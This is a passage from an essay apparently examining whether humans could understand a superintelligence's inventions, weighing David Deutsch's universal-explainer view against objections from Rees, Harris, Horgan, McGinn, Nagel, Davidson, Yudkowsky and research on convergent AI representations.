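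A pupil who understands multiplication and knows that 47 × 36 is 1,692 can find 47 × 37 by adding another 47, while a pupil who only follows the steps has to start again. The first pupil could also notice that an answer of 16,920 must be wrong, because 50 × 36 is only 1,800. This pupil uses paper to keep track of numbers that would be hard to remember, but still knows what each one is for. A person could also work out 47 × 36 by colouring rows of cells under Rule 110, given a suitable starting row. The answer would eventually appear in coded form, but nothing in the rows would help the person work out 47 × 37.

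A long proof is a harder case, because a reader can check every line and still not understand why the conclusion is true. Anyone who can reliably check each step can check a proof of any length, even if they can hold only a few lines in mind. Suppose someone cuts two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard, leaving 62 squares, and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover them, each domino covering two neighbouring squares. A computer could try every arrangement and print a record of its search. Each line would record a simple fact, such as that a domino in one place forces another beside it, or that a certain square has no free neighbour. A patient reader could check all of these lines, many thousands of them, and know for certain that the dominoes cannot cover the board.

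A reader of the printed record might have no idea why dominoes cannot cover a chessboard that is missing two opposite corners. Every domino covers one black square and one white one, but the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other. Someone who sees this can tell at once that it is also impossible to cover a ten-by-ten board without two opposite corners, or a chessboard missing any two squares of the same colour. The reader of the printed record would need another printout to find that out.

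Notes can also help a reader understand the printed record. A reader might write in the margin that the last 400 lines rule out every arrangement with a domino lying flat in a certain corner. The reader understands that sentence, can reason from it instead of the 400 lines, and can use it on questions the computer was not working on. A mark that is useful only as input for the next rule lets the reader continue without understanding. Mathematicians read long proofs largely by making summaries like the margin note, but no theorem about universal machines guarantees that every long computation can be summarized this way.

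### Which grades the argument secures

The fifth premise of the argument from universality holds for the lower grades of understanding, but it is false for the higher ones if carrying out every step does not by itself bring understanding. Someone who worked through a superintelligence's program for designing an engine would have the design and instructions for building it. With the right materials, they could build the engine and use it. They could also check it against any test that someone could write down as a procedure. But they might not know which tests to choose, just as the people who first put chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators did not know to test for damage to the ozone layer.

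Whether carrying out every step counts as following an invention depends on which steps they are. If the invention is a program or a proof, a person with unlimited patience could go through it line by line, as with the chessboard. A physical machine is different, because the steps by which a mind designs it are not the steps by which it works. Someone who simulated Jacob Perkins's brain on paper would work through the chemistry of nerve cells and never come across a compressor. They could instead simulate the refrigerator molecule by molecule and confirm each collision. They would then be following something, but at a level of detail where nobody could pick out the boiling or the condensing.

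Universality does not settle whether a person could grasp or extend an invention. The system of person and notebook might do both. Asked how to heat a house, the system might produce a design for a heat pump, and the person would write out the answer without understanding it. To grasp a refrigerator themselves, the person would need ideas such as pressure and boiling point, which summarise the behaviour of trillions of molecules in a few words. Turing's results do not show that every invention has such a short description, or that a human could understand it.

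## Can people explain anything that can be explained?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, is as confident as Egan, but he argues from the nature of explanation. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he claimed that people can understand anything that has an explanation. He was answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had pointed out that a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory and suggested that some aspects of reality might likewise be beyond our brains.

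Deutsch replied that if Rees meant our brains are too slow or have too little memory, people can make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. But if Rees meant that our brains are the wrong kind, so that no equipment would help, he was claiming that part of the world is inexplicable, which Deutsch called "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". Deutsch wrote that believing in a realm only superhumans can explain is no better than keeping the myth of Persephone.

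In that myth, the god of the underworld carries Persephone off and makes her spend part of every year with him. While she is away, her grieving mother lets nothing grow, which causes winter. Deutsch objects that a storyteller could change the gods or their motives and explain winter just as well. The modern explanation is that Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere gets more direct sunlight for half the year. Changing much of that explanation would make it contradict known facts, such as Australia having summer in December. For Deutsch, a good explanation is one that is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts.

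### Explicable to whom?

The second half of the dilemma equates "inexplicable to humans" with "inexplicable". Suppose some aliens teach a theory of gravity, test it by experiment and use it to build engines, but no human can grasp it. Their theory would be a good explanation by Deutsch's own standard. Gravity would still be lawful, and it wouldn't be supernatural just because humans couldn't understand it, any more than quantum theory is supernatural because chimpanzees can't learn it.

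Deutsch has a better case if we read him as giving advice about method. A scientist could say that any puzzle is beyond the human mind, so the claim doesn't help explain any particular puzzle, and a researcher who believed it would stop looking. But a claim can be useless as an explanation and still be true. In 1600, the claim that some planets had moons too faint to see would have explained nothing, and astronomers would have been right to ignore it. It was true nonetheless, and in 1610 Galileo saw four moons around Jupiter.

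In the podcast conversation *Surviving the Cosmos*, the writer Sam Harris (2016) asked Deutsch about a more general principle from the book. Deutsch holds that, with the right knowledge, people can achieve anything the laws of nature don't forbid. He argues that if something stayed out of reach no matter what people knew, that would be a regularity in nature, and some law would have to explain it. Harris wondered whether this was a trick of words. He imagined two surgeons on an island with a friend who has appendicitis. They know exactly how to remove an appendix, but everything on the island has the consistency of soft cheese. Deutsch accepted that they might be unable to save their friend. He said the laws of physics impose restrictions like this because people are in particular places at particular times.

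A brain is also a particular arrangement of materials. If human brains could not form a certain idea, the reason would presumably lie in how their cells connect, and a scientist might even work out what that reason was. So a limit on our understanding could have an ordinary natural explanation, just as the surgeons' limit does. Deutsch's answer to such a limit is that the laws of physics also allow people to change their brains, and much of his case depends on this.

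The science journalist John Horgan reviewed the book for Scientific American in *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* and thought Rees was more scientific than Deutsch. He argued that natural selection shaped us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. He thought quantum mechanics, Deutsch's own subject, showed that we were already reaching our limits, because physicists accept it for its accurate predictions but most can't make sense of it. Deutsch thinks it makes perfect sense under the many-worlds interpretation, in which an electron that could take several paths takes all of them, in different universes. Horgan answered that very few other physicists find this compelling, and asked whether an explanation that convinces almost nobody is really an explanation.

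The point about evolution proves less than Horgan wanted. Understanding black holes never helped anyone's ancestors have more children, yet physicists now understand a good deal about them, so human abilities clearly extend beyond what selection favoured. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, an interview for a software company's podcast, Deutsch guessed that creativity evolved to help early people pick up customs and skills from one another. An ape can copy a simple movement, but to copy a complicated action a learner has to work out what it is for. People rarely used this ability to ask whether there was a better way to make a campfire. If Deutsch is right, the origin of creativity explains why our understanding extends so far past its original use, but it doesn't show that we can understand everything.

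Physicists can use quantum mechanics, check it, follow its calculations and extend it to new devices. They disagree about what it implies about the world, which is part of understanding the theory. A century of disagreement might mean that human brains can't answer the question, or that no experiment has yet distinguished between the rival interpretations. Horgan mentions that Einstein never accepted the theory, but Einstein understood it well enough to discover, with two colleagues in 1935, one of its strangest consequences, that measurements on two distant particles can match in ways that seem to require a link between them.

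### A program that explains

Deutsch's argument that people can understand everything relies on more than the power of computers. He uses the term *universal explainer* for a being that can create and grasp any explanation that exists to be grasped. A laptop is a universal computer without being a universal explainer. As he told Sana, a human brain, a chess engine and a large language model (the kind of program behind today's chatbots) differ as hardware only in speed and memory, but they run different programs. People run one that creates explanations, and Deutsch says nobody yet understands this program even in principle.

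This lets him avoid Salamon's objection about mice, since her mice would have the hardware without the program. But he then needs another reason to think the human program has no limits.

His reason in the book is that some systems make what he calls a "jump to universality". The Romans wrote numbers with letters such as I, V, X and M, and needed new symbols or very long rows of M's to write much larger ones. With ten digits whose value depends on their position, anyone can write any whole number, and an eleventh digit would not make more numbers possible to write. Deutsch thinks the ability to explain is similar, in that a creature either lacks it or has all of it, and further improvement only makes the creature faster at explaining.

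With numerals, though, everyone knows what the full list contains, so it is easy to prove that ten digits cover it. Turing could do much the same for computation, because he had a precise definition of a machine that follows rules. Nobody has a precise definition of all possible explanations, so nobody can prove that people can reach them all. And if we don't yet understand the program that creates explanations, it is hard to be sure that there are none it can't create. Deutsch accepts that he has no proof. In *The Deutsch Files III*, a conversation with Naval (2024), he treated claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program with the full range of human mental abilities, as matters that people could argue about but not prove.

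People also acquire explanations differently from how computers acquire programs. A universal computer can run any program a user loads, without having to work anything out first. Deutsch himself insists that nobody can transfer knowledge to a person this way. A learner has to guess what the teacher means from the teacher's words and actions. He told Sana that this is why we all end up with our own version of our native language. On this account, a superintelligence couldn't simply give us its explanation of an engine. We would have to recreate the explanation ourselves, starting from the ideas we already have.

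A lock with nine dials, each numbered 0 to 9, has a billion combinations. Someone who tries them at random will probably never find the one that opens it. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the same person needs at most 90 tries. A good teacher provides something like the clicks, by breaking an idea into parts and telling the learner when each part is right. The universality of our hardware guarantees at most that, with enough memory, some state of a brain would count as understanding the engine. It doesn't guarantee that there are steps toward that state which a human could recognize as right.

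### Surgery for a chimpanzee

Harris tried to persuade Deutsch that there must be limits. He suggested that a superintelligent alien who came to Earth to teach us everything might get no further than Deutsch would in teaching quantum computation to a chicken. Deutsch answered that explanations are a form of information, and that the only way to process information is the one Turing described. A chicken's neurons are probably about as fast as ours, he said, so the difference must be that it lacks the memory and the right knowledge, such as how to learn a language or what an explanation is.

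Deutsch guessed that a chimpanzee's brain is big enough to hold the knowledge of how to learn a language, and that only a means of getting the knowledge in is missing. Surgeons who could alter individual connections in its brain might supply that knowledge, and the chimpanzee would in effect become a person. In a later podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch*, he said a smaller brain might be enough because people use only a little of what they know at any one time. While he was talking, for example, he was not using his ability to play the piano or drive a car. He thought the operation would be highly immoral because it would deliberately create a person in a deficient brain.

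He gave Harris much the same answer about the alien. If its lesson took up a terabyte and a human brain could hold only 100 gigabytes, an illustrative figure, people could enlarge their brains, and no law of physics prevents this. They have been adding to their memory and speed since they invented writing, he said, and implants would continue what computers have begun.

But the chimpanzee example mostly supports Rees. If surgery could enable a chimpanzee to understand quantum theory, then chimpanzees can understand it in the same sense that Deutsch says we can understand the alien. Rees was talking about chimpanzees as they are now. He could agree that both species would understand more with different brains, and add that, compared with the alien, we are like the chimpanzee before surgery.

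Deutsch could reply that the chimpanzee needs somebody else to invent the surgery, whereas people can improve themselves. That is a real difference, and he is right that people have done it before, with writing, but it isn't clear that they could always do it again. To design an implant that makes an alien idea thinkable, people might first have to know what thinking the idea involves. They could ask the alien to design the implant, but then, like the chimpanzee, they would be relying on a surgeon whose work they couldn't judge.

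### Would an enlarged person still be one of us?

According to a summary of *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a June 2025 post, the blogger Axio argued that Deutsch confuses what an idealised mind could do with what actual people can do. Axio also argued that Deutsch rescues his claim by changing what "human" means, because a radically enlarged human would have a different kind of intelligence. A summary of a second post, *The Universality Misconception in AI* (2025), adds that a truly universal mind would have to handle unlimited complexity, which no finite mind can. Axio instead sees a continuum, with chess engines at one end, people much further along it, and at the far end an ideal explainer that could never exist.

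The objection that minds are finite is true but does little to weaken Deutsch's claim, because he has always made an exception for speed and memory. His claim requires these to be the only limits, and the length of Axio's continuum doesn't show whether they are.

The complaint about changing the meaning of "human" is more serious, but it can be taken too far. A typical five-year-old couldn't understand calculus, however well it was explained. Many eighteen-year-olds can, after their brains have changed a great deal. We don't say that calculus was beyond that person, or that a different being learned it. Gradually getting used to an implant over twenty years might be no more of a break in identity than growing up.

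Whether the implant's owner understands also depends on what the implant does. A person can already store a terabyte of text, about 500 million pages, on a drive smaller than a matchbox, so an implant that only added storage would be like a notebook. A more useful implant might let its owner keep fifty ideas in mind at once instead of a handful. If the owner still chose the questions and saw for themselves why the answers were right, it would be natural to say that they understood. But an implant could also do the reasoning and pass on only its conclusions, in which case the owner would understand no more than Searle does in the Chinese room.

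So some people with enlarged brains would still be people, and some of what they understood would count as human understanding. But that leaves open what people can understand with the brains they have now. If the alien's lesson requires a bigger brain, we can't understand it until somebody builds one, and Deutsch's first answer to Rees becomes a prediction about technology.

Harris, like Vinge, imagined minds a million times faster than ours, which would do about 20,000 years of thinking in a week. Deutsch replied that after the first year of thinking they would want to take us along with them, and that we could adopt their ideas where they were better and argue with them where they weren't. At that speed, though, the first year would take about half a minute. Deutsch expected slower AIs to come earlier, along with brain add-ons that would let people keep pace.

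Harris asked what would happen if people learned to build a superhuman AI before they learned to connect anything like it to a brain. Deutsch found this "a bit implausible". In the ten years since, AI has improved greatly, while brain implants are mostly still experimental devices that help paralysed people move a cursor or speak. It now looks as though the AI will come first, and if so, people will have to try to understand its inventions with ordinary brains.

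### Which people are universal explainers?

If universality is all or nothing, there must be a line somewhere between a chimpanzee and a physicist, and it matters which people are above it. Harris imagined that a plague in 1850 had killed everyone with an IQ over 100, and that none of the survivors' descendants ever scored higher. He thought it obvious that there would be no internet and probably no concept of computation, so the subject would be closed to the human race.

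Deutsch rejected the premise because he thinks IQ depends on culture and would recover. Harris then asked him to imagine seven billion people who couldn't begin to understand Turing. Deutsch said something like this had really happened, "for almost the whole of human existence". People had the same creative ability we have, but lived in cultures that suppressed it, and their tools hardly changed for tens of thousands of years.

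Deutsch's answer works well for our ancestors. A baby from 50,000 years ago, brought up in Oxford today, could probably learn to program a computer. If so, an observer who watched the Stone Age for 10,000 years and concluded that quantum theory was beyond human brains would have been wrong. An observer could make the same mistake about us. But Harris was asking about people who lacked the ability, and Deutsch answered with people who had it and didn't use it. His example shows that a long failure can have a cultural cause, but it doesn't rule out failures caused by a lack of ability.

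Patel cited a survey of adult literacy in which between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans were at the lowest level, unable to perform tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing and, if they couldn't, whether that refuted the theory of universal explainers.

Deutsch said they could. He agreed that people with brain damage so severe that they can't do even what an ape can do would need repairs to their hardware, but he was sure that the hardware couldn't be at fault in a quarter of the population. He mentioned his friend Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to migrate to a very foreign country and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Someone from a culture where people think in terms of pride and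 fear instead of logic would have to learn much more than a language before quantum computing made sense, but he thought they could learn that too.

Patel objected that identical twins who grow up in different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. He said the correlation would be about the same if one person took the test on two different days. He asked why different families would produce such similar scores if culture explained the differences. Deutsch answered that correlations are everywhere and that researchers can't control for everything. He suggested that IQ might depend on how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and that adults might respond, without realising it, to something in the child's appearance that twins share.

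Nobody has found such a trait, and the explanation is a poor one by Deutsch's own standard. If researchers ruled out appearance, he could suggest the child's voice, and if they ruled out the fourth year, he could try the second. "Interest" and "culture" can be just as flexible. When someone works at linear algebra for years and fails, a defender of Deutsch can always say that they didn't want it enough or lacked some earlier piece of knowledge. That may often be true, but if every failure can be explained this way, no failure could show that the theory was wrong.

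On the other hand, the twin studies don't show what Patel needed either. They measure how people differ in the conditions they live in, not what the same people could do with better help. Short sight also runs strongly in families, yet glasses let short-sighted people read a blackboard without changing their genes. Culture clearly affects IQ scores as well. In many countries, average scores rose by about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, which is far too fast for genetic change. An IQ test also lasts only an hour or two, so it can't show what people would understand with unlimited patience. But the twin studies do make it unlikely that, within an ordinary lifetime, only interest and culture separate people who can follow quantum computing from people who can't.

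A sharp line between universal explainers and everything else also fits borderline cases poorly. Deutsch himself told Patel that there is "not that much difference" at the border between damaged hardware and missing knowledge. The ability to explain things develops gradually in children and declines gradually in people with dementia. Deutsch could say that these people are universal explainers with very little speed or memory, but then the same might be true of chimpanzees. If universality comes in degrees instead, a typical adult may not have reached the highest one.

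Harris remarked that, on Deutsch's view, we had "just barely crossed the finish line into infinity". It seems suspicious that the last important threshold would lie just below us. Deutsch could reasonably reply that culture changes far faster than brains evolve, so the first species to cross such a threshold would be building cities and writing books about its place in the universe long before evolution could make it much cleverer. We should therefore expect to find ourselves just above the line, if there is one. But the same reasoning would apply if there were another line further up that we hadn't reached, and we would have no obvious way to tell from below it.

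### Deutsch on present-day AI

Deutsch's view of what people can understand doesn't depend on how soon AGI arrives. He told Harris that an AGI would be a person, and could differ from us only in its knowledge, speed and memory. Its inventions would be like those of a human civilisation far ahead of ours. In December 2025 he said in The Spectator's *David Deutsch* (2025) that AGI was nowhere near and that large language models were not the way to achieve it. He estimated to Sana that they let him write about twice as fast, but he said they were progressing in almost the opposite direction from AGI. On 30 July 2026 he led a discussion on the limitations of language models for a programme listed in University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence*.

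Deutsch has also said what would change his mind. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that he met Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 24 September 2025 and discussed whether a language model might solve quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory. Altman asked about a future model that did this and could also describe why it had chosen the problem and how it had found the answer. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing. He thinks human thought consists mainly of choosing what to care about, and only then of guessing at explanations and criticising them.

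Nine months after the *Spectator* interview, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem. People had chosen the problem for the model, so it didn't pass the test that Deutsch and Altman had agreed on. But its solution makes it harder to argue that such programs only rearrange what people already know. Deutsch could hold that a program can find a proof without creating an explanation. In that case, nobody would have understood the proof when the program printed it, and a person would have to be the first to explain it.

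## Are there ideas no human mind could hold?

If Deutsch is right, only limits of speed and memory could keep us from understanding a superintelligence's explanations. The *plateau objection* is that human understanding stops at some bound while invention continues past it. The bound might be one of quantity, if an explanation were too long for anyone to read or remember. It might also be one of kind, if an explanation fit on a single page but depended on an idea that no human brain can form, just as no dog can form the idea of a prime number. A bound in kind is the more serious problem for Egan and Deutsch, because more time and paper would not overcome it.

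### Cognitive closure

The philosopher David Hume believed that all our ideas are copies of things we have sensed or felt. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn imagined a mind for which this was true. Such a mind could heat a sealed container of gas and find that the pressure rose, and it might well wonder why. The pressure rises because gas consists of molecules, which hit the walls harder and more often when the gas is hot. But the mind could never have the idea of a molecule, because it has never sensed one.

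McGinn would call this mind *cognitively closed* to the theory of molecules. He defines a type of mind as closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp it. The molecules still exist, and other types of mind can understand them. A closed mind may recognise the problem it cannot solve. It could own a pressure cooker and test the safety valve, but it could not understand what was happening inside.

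McGinn argued that we are in this position with consciousness. He reasoned that some natural property of the brain must explain why we have experiences, and that people have two ways to look for it. Introspection reveals a pain, but not how the pain depends on the brain. If scientists study the brain instead, they observe cells and their activity, and they will introduce only the concepts they need to explain that activity, which do not include pain. McGinn concluded that neither method could ever reveal the property. He added that larger brains would not help our descendants as long as they formed their concepts in these two ways.

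The missing theory could even be simple. Kuhn's summary in *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, which McGinn approved in June 2026, reports a comparison between pain and language. The ability to feel pain appeared early in evolution and doesn't need a very complex brain, whereas language came late and needs a much more complex one. Language ought to be harder to explain, yet people have made far more progress with it.

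So McGinn describes what the plateau objection requires, a short explanation that humans can't understand. But his reasons are specific to consciousness. He thinks human minds understand things by breaking them into elements and finding the laws by which the elements combine, a method that works well for engines and medicines. He suspects that our talent for physics prevents us from understanding consciousness. McGinn (1993) later extended his diagnosis to other problems, but only to philosophical ones. If he is right, we might never understand a device that produced a new kind of experience, but we would have no special reason to think a new engine was beyond us.

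### Is every mind bounded?

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve, from *mysteries*, which they are not. In one of his examples, rats can learn many mazes, but not one that requires turning right at every prime-numbered fork. Chomsky considers it a truism that human brains, being biological organs, also have limits of this sort.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that any finite mind has some built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". His argument does not depend on evolution, so it applies to a superintelligence as much as to us.

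Egan could accept all of this. The halting problem limits every computer in the same way, whether it is a laptop or a supercomputer. Fodor argues that every mind has limits, but he doesn't show that a superintelligence's would be wider than ours. Chomsky's rat example shows that limits differ between species, but we already knew that less intelligent animals can't understand everything we can.

Some limits also matter less once an invention exists. *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) points out that a mind may be limited by more than its stock of concepts. It may, for example, be limited in *abduction*, the forming of hypotheses that would explain the evidence. A person who would never have arrived at a hypothesis may still understand it when somebody else states it. When the biologist Thomas Huxley first understood Darwin's theory of natural selection, he reportedly thought how stupid he had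 been not to think of it himself.

Critics of Fodor have also argued that people can borrow concepts they could not have formed. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet he could talk about elms because other people knew the difference. In the same way, someone could say that an engine works by "X", meaning whatever the superintelligence means by that word. They could then ask questions about X and repeat the answers. But Putnam still couldn't pick out an elm, and a person who borrowed the word "X" might understand the engine no better than before.

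### Truths in another language

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that there could be truths humans are unable to grasp. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) sets out his argument. Nagel asks us to consider people whose mental age stays at nine for life. They will never grasp some truths that other adults can. He then imagines beings as far above us as we are above these people, and suggests that these beings might grasp truths we never could. He finds it "crazily self-important" to suppose that the universe contains only what we can think about.

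The comparison with nine-year-olds is better than Vinge's with goldfish, because nine-year-olds already give and follow explanations. But it doesn't show that the higher beings are possible, or that they would be beyond us in kind. The nine-year-olds may be held back by limited memory and attention, and notes and patient teachers could partly make up for those limits.

Nagel's main opponent was Donald Davidson, who argued that nobody can make sense of a truth expressible in some other language but not in ours. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) attacked the idea that different groups might organise experience by wholly different sets of concepts. He reasoned that such a group's beliefs would have to be "largely true but not translatable", and that we don't understand truth apart from translation.

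Davidson was relying on the logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown how to define truth for a language using sentences such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white." The second half translates the German sentence quoted in the first. Without a translation we could not write the second half, and Davidson thought we would then have no idea what we meant by calling the German sentence true.

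Davidson supported this by describing how people learn to interpret strangers. If a stranger says the same word whenever it starts to rain, an interpreter will take the word to mean rain, and so will credit the stranger with a belief the interpreter shares. Lepore (1998), in *Conceptual schemes*, explains that on Davidson's view any successful interpreter will find a speaker's beliefs largely true and largely like the interpreter's own.

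We could have reason to call a superintelligence's beliefs true without translating them. Suppose it writes pages of symbols that nobody can read, another machine builds an engine from them, and the engine runs. The best explanation would be that the pages contain a good deal of truth about engines.

It is also unclear how much we may add to "our" language before we translate. If we can't add new words, then there were already truths English could not express, since the English of 1500 could not say that water contains oxygen. But if we can, we could add the superintelligence's own words to English, and translation would be no more of an achievement than borrowing a word.

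Edward shows that a complete translation might not be enough for understanding. A child who knows the rules of chess sees a player resign and asks why. The players answer that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and they demonstrate on the board. The child still doesn't understand, and tests show that the child will never understand such explanations, except in very simple positions. Yet the explanation uses only concepts the child has, such as "king" and "move". Davidson could therefore admit that some truths are beyond our understanding while insisting that all of them can be put into English.

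The child's difficulty may be the number of possibilities, though. If the losing player had three turns before the final move and 30 possible replies at each, a full list of what could happen would have 27,000 lines. A patient enough child could check them all and would then know that checkmate was unavoidable, but might be no better at seeing it in the next game.

### A brain of sufficient design

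The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) applied the idea of a bound in kind to minds that people might build or become. In *Complex Novelty*, he responded to a character in Egan's novel *Permutation City* who can live forever, has already studied mathematics and the brain, and is now happily carving his 162,329th table leg. Yudkowsky found this horrifying and argued that a growing mind need never run out of new things to learn.

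Yudkowsky's main example was the Rubik's Cube. A beginner who works on one for long enough may discover the idea of an *operator*, a sequence of turns that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. The idea is useful well beyond the Cube and makes group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, easier to invent. Yudkowsky was willing to bet that nobody could teach the idea of an operator to a chimpanzee. He thought some insights need "a brain of sufficient size and sufficient design", that humans are not the maximum, and that there is probably no maximum. He noted that Egan seemed to believe the opposite.

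Yudkowsky said he would not explore this claim further in the post, but he used the Busy Beaver numbers to suggest that insights never run out. These numbers record the longest that a Turing machine with a given number of states can run on a blank tape before it stops. The longest run is 1 step with one state, 6 with two, 21 with three and 107 with four. A four-state machine that is still running on a blank tape after 107 steps will therefore never stop. No program can compute the whole list, because such a program would solve the halting problem. Yudkowsky took this to suggest that larger machines keep doing new things that no summary of the smaller ones covers.

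When Yudkowsky wrote, people believed that the five-state Busy Beaver number was 47,176,870, and in 2024 an online group of mostly amateur researchers proved it. Their success illustrates the weakness of his example. An endless supply of insights need not include any that humans can't understand, just as there are infinitely many whole numbers but a child could write down any one of them, given time. Support for a limit on the kinds of ideas humans can understand has to come from the "sufficient design" half of his claim, and his only support for that half was the example of the chimpanzee.

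Other critics of Egan share Harris's doubt that we have only just crossed the last important threshold. They argue that it would be a surprising coincidence if brains just good enough for farming and writing were also good enough for everything else. A simpler guess is that understanding has many levels, and that our ancestors started a civilisation as soon as they reached one that allowed it.

Universalists answer that both achievements require the same ability. To found a civilisation, people must be able to define new ideas in terms of old ones, write them down, and correct them. If that ability is also all that understanding requires, minds above the threshold can differ only in speed and memory, and there is no coincidence to explain. Something similar happened with computers. Charles Babbage's first calculating engine could only produce certain kinds of numerical table. In the 1830s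 he designed a more flexible one that would have been universal apart from its limited memory, although nobody had yet thought of universality.

This answer removes the coincidence only if minds are like computers in having a single top level, which nobody has proved. Relativity shows that human brains can cope with far more than farming, but not that they can cope with everything.

### Calculating without a picture

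The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Michael Vlerick and the physicist Taner Edis think that people who believe in closure conflate several kinds of limit. *The end of science?* (2020) first separates the ability to represent something accurately from the ability to imagine it. Its example is the tesseract, a four-dimensional cube. Nobody can picture one as they can picture an ordinary cube, but anyone can work out how many corners it has. Each corner of a square can be labelled with two digits, each 0 or 1, which gives four corners. A cube's corners need three digits, which gives eight, and a tesseract's need four, which gives sixteen.

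Quantum mechanics is a much harder test. In one experiment, a half-silvered mirror splits a beam of light between two paths, and a second one recombines the paths in front of two detectors. Physicists send in one photon, or particle of light, at a time. When they block either path, the first detector clicks for one photon in four. When both paths are open and have the right lengths, it never clicks, even though it seems that it should click for one in two.

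The calculation is short. Quantum mechanics assigns each path an *amplitude*, a number that can be negative, and the square of the amplitude gives the probability. For the first detector the two amplitudes are ½ and −½, so each path alone gives a probability of ¼. When both are open, physicists add the amplitudes before squaring, and the total is zero. For the other detector the amplitudes are ½ and ½. They add up to 1, so every photon arrives there. (In general, amplitudes are complex numbers, the kind for which Bombelli worked out the rules.)

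Physicists often compare photon interference to waves cancelling out, and Boudry and colleagues describe how much such comparisons help. A beginner has to trust the mathematics even for trivial results, while an expert often knows what sort of answer to expect before calculating it and can sense when an answer is wrong. But no everyday picture fits completely, because a wave spreads out while a photon sets off only one detector.

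An expert who can answer new questions in this way understands quantum mechanics in the sense that matters for an invention, even if they can't picture it. So if no one could visualise a superintelligence's engine, that alone would be a poor reason to call it incomprehensible. But the example doesn't settle whether there are theories humans can't understand, because humans discovered quantum mechanics, and a theory we couldn't represent at all would not appear in the history of physics.

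Boudry and colleagues also distinguish what an unaided brain can do from what people can do with tools and one another. Nobody can see ultraviolet light, but instruments convert it into something visible. Nobody can work out the climate in their head, but computer models help people understand a good deal about it. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle, but the scientific community does. They argue that anyone who claims an idea is beyond human understanding should show that no possible combination of such aids would bring us closer to it.

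That standard is almost impossible to meet. McGinn was immodest to be so certain, but people who say that nothing is closed to us face an equally heavy burden. Boudry and colleagues don't go that far. They expect a soft limit rather than a hard one, with each advance taking more effort than the last, and they accept that eventually nobody might be able to grasp some theories. If a superintelligence kept inventing at full speed while people slowed down, a soft limit would leave people behind almost as surely as a hard one.

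### Would a different mind have different concepts?

People would have a better chance of understanding a superintelligence's inventions if it thought in roughly the concepts we use. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed that it would. According to his *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the structure of the world leads a wide range of minds to the same concepts. For example, a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but the amount of gas, its volume and its temperature are enough to predict how hard it pushes on a piston. Any mind that had to predict this without tracking every molecule would benefit from noticing the same few quantities.

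In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell proved a mathematical version of this. Suppose somebody tosses a bent coin 2,000 times and records the results in two batches. The coin's bias explains everything the batches have in common, and either batch alone is enough to estimate it closely. Wentworth and Lorell showed that when a concept meets these two conditions, any other mind that makes the same predictions and can also explain what the batches have in common must have concepts from which one can work out the bias. This guarantees the kind of translation Davidson wanted, but without further assumptions the guarantee covers only concepts that meet the two conditions.

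Researchers have also compared the concepts of AI models that different teams trained separately. A model represents each text or image as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for items it treats as similar. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that more capable language models agreed more closely with models trained on images about which items were similar. They suggested that all such models are converging on one representation of reality. The agreement was still low, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 would be perfect.

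Rishi Jha and colleagues found a closer match between text models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). They trained a program to translate one model's lists of numbers into another's without ever showing it the same text in both forms. The translations scored as high as 0.92 for similarity to the second model's real lists, where 1 means that two lists point in exactly the same direction. This would hardly be possible if the two models had organised their material in unrelated ways.

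Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can get higher similarity scores merely because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in how the networks arranged items overall disappeared. Models trained on text still agreed to some extent with models trained on images about which items were close neighbours.

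These results count against the idea that every new mind will have its own private concepts. But the models may agree because they all learned from text and photographs made by people. Minds that agree that wolves are similar to dogs also may not share the ideas behind an engine that no human has thought of. And if models converge as they become more capable, superintelligences might agree with one another on concepts that humans never reached.

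### How would anyone know?

In a 2022 essay, *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?*, the physicist David Wolpert considered the problem of detecting whether there are ideas that no human mind could hold. He emphasised how limited human language is and asked whether our mathematics is just as limited, since people ultimately express it in language. Everything anyone has written in either is a finite string of symbols from a finite set. If some part of reality could not be expressed that way, we might never notice it was missing.

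This may be a real limit, but a superintelligence running on an ordinary computer would share it, because everything in the computer's memory is also a finite string of symbols, 0s and 1s.

In *Ineffable Facts, Deep Ignorance, and the Sub-Algebra Hypothesis, Part 2* (Blog of the APA, 2017), the philosopher Thomas Hofweber compared the facts humans can represent to the whole numbers, positive and negative. Adding, subtracting or multiplying whole numbers only gives more whole numbers. Someone who knew only those numbers and operations would never come across a half, although there is one between every whole number and the next. The facts we can represent might be closed off in the same way, with nothing to suggest that there are others.

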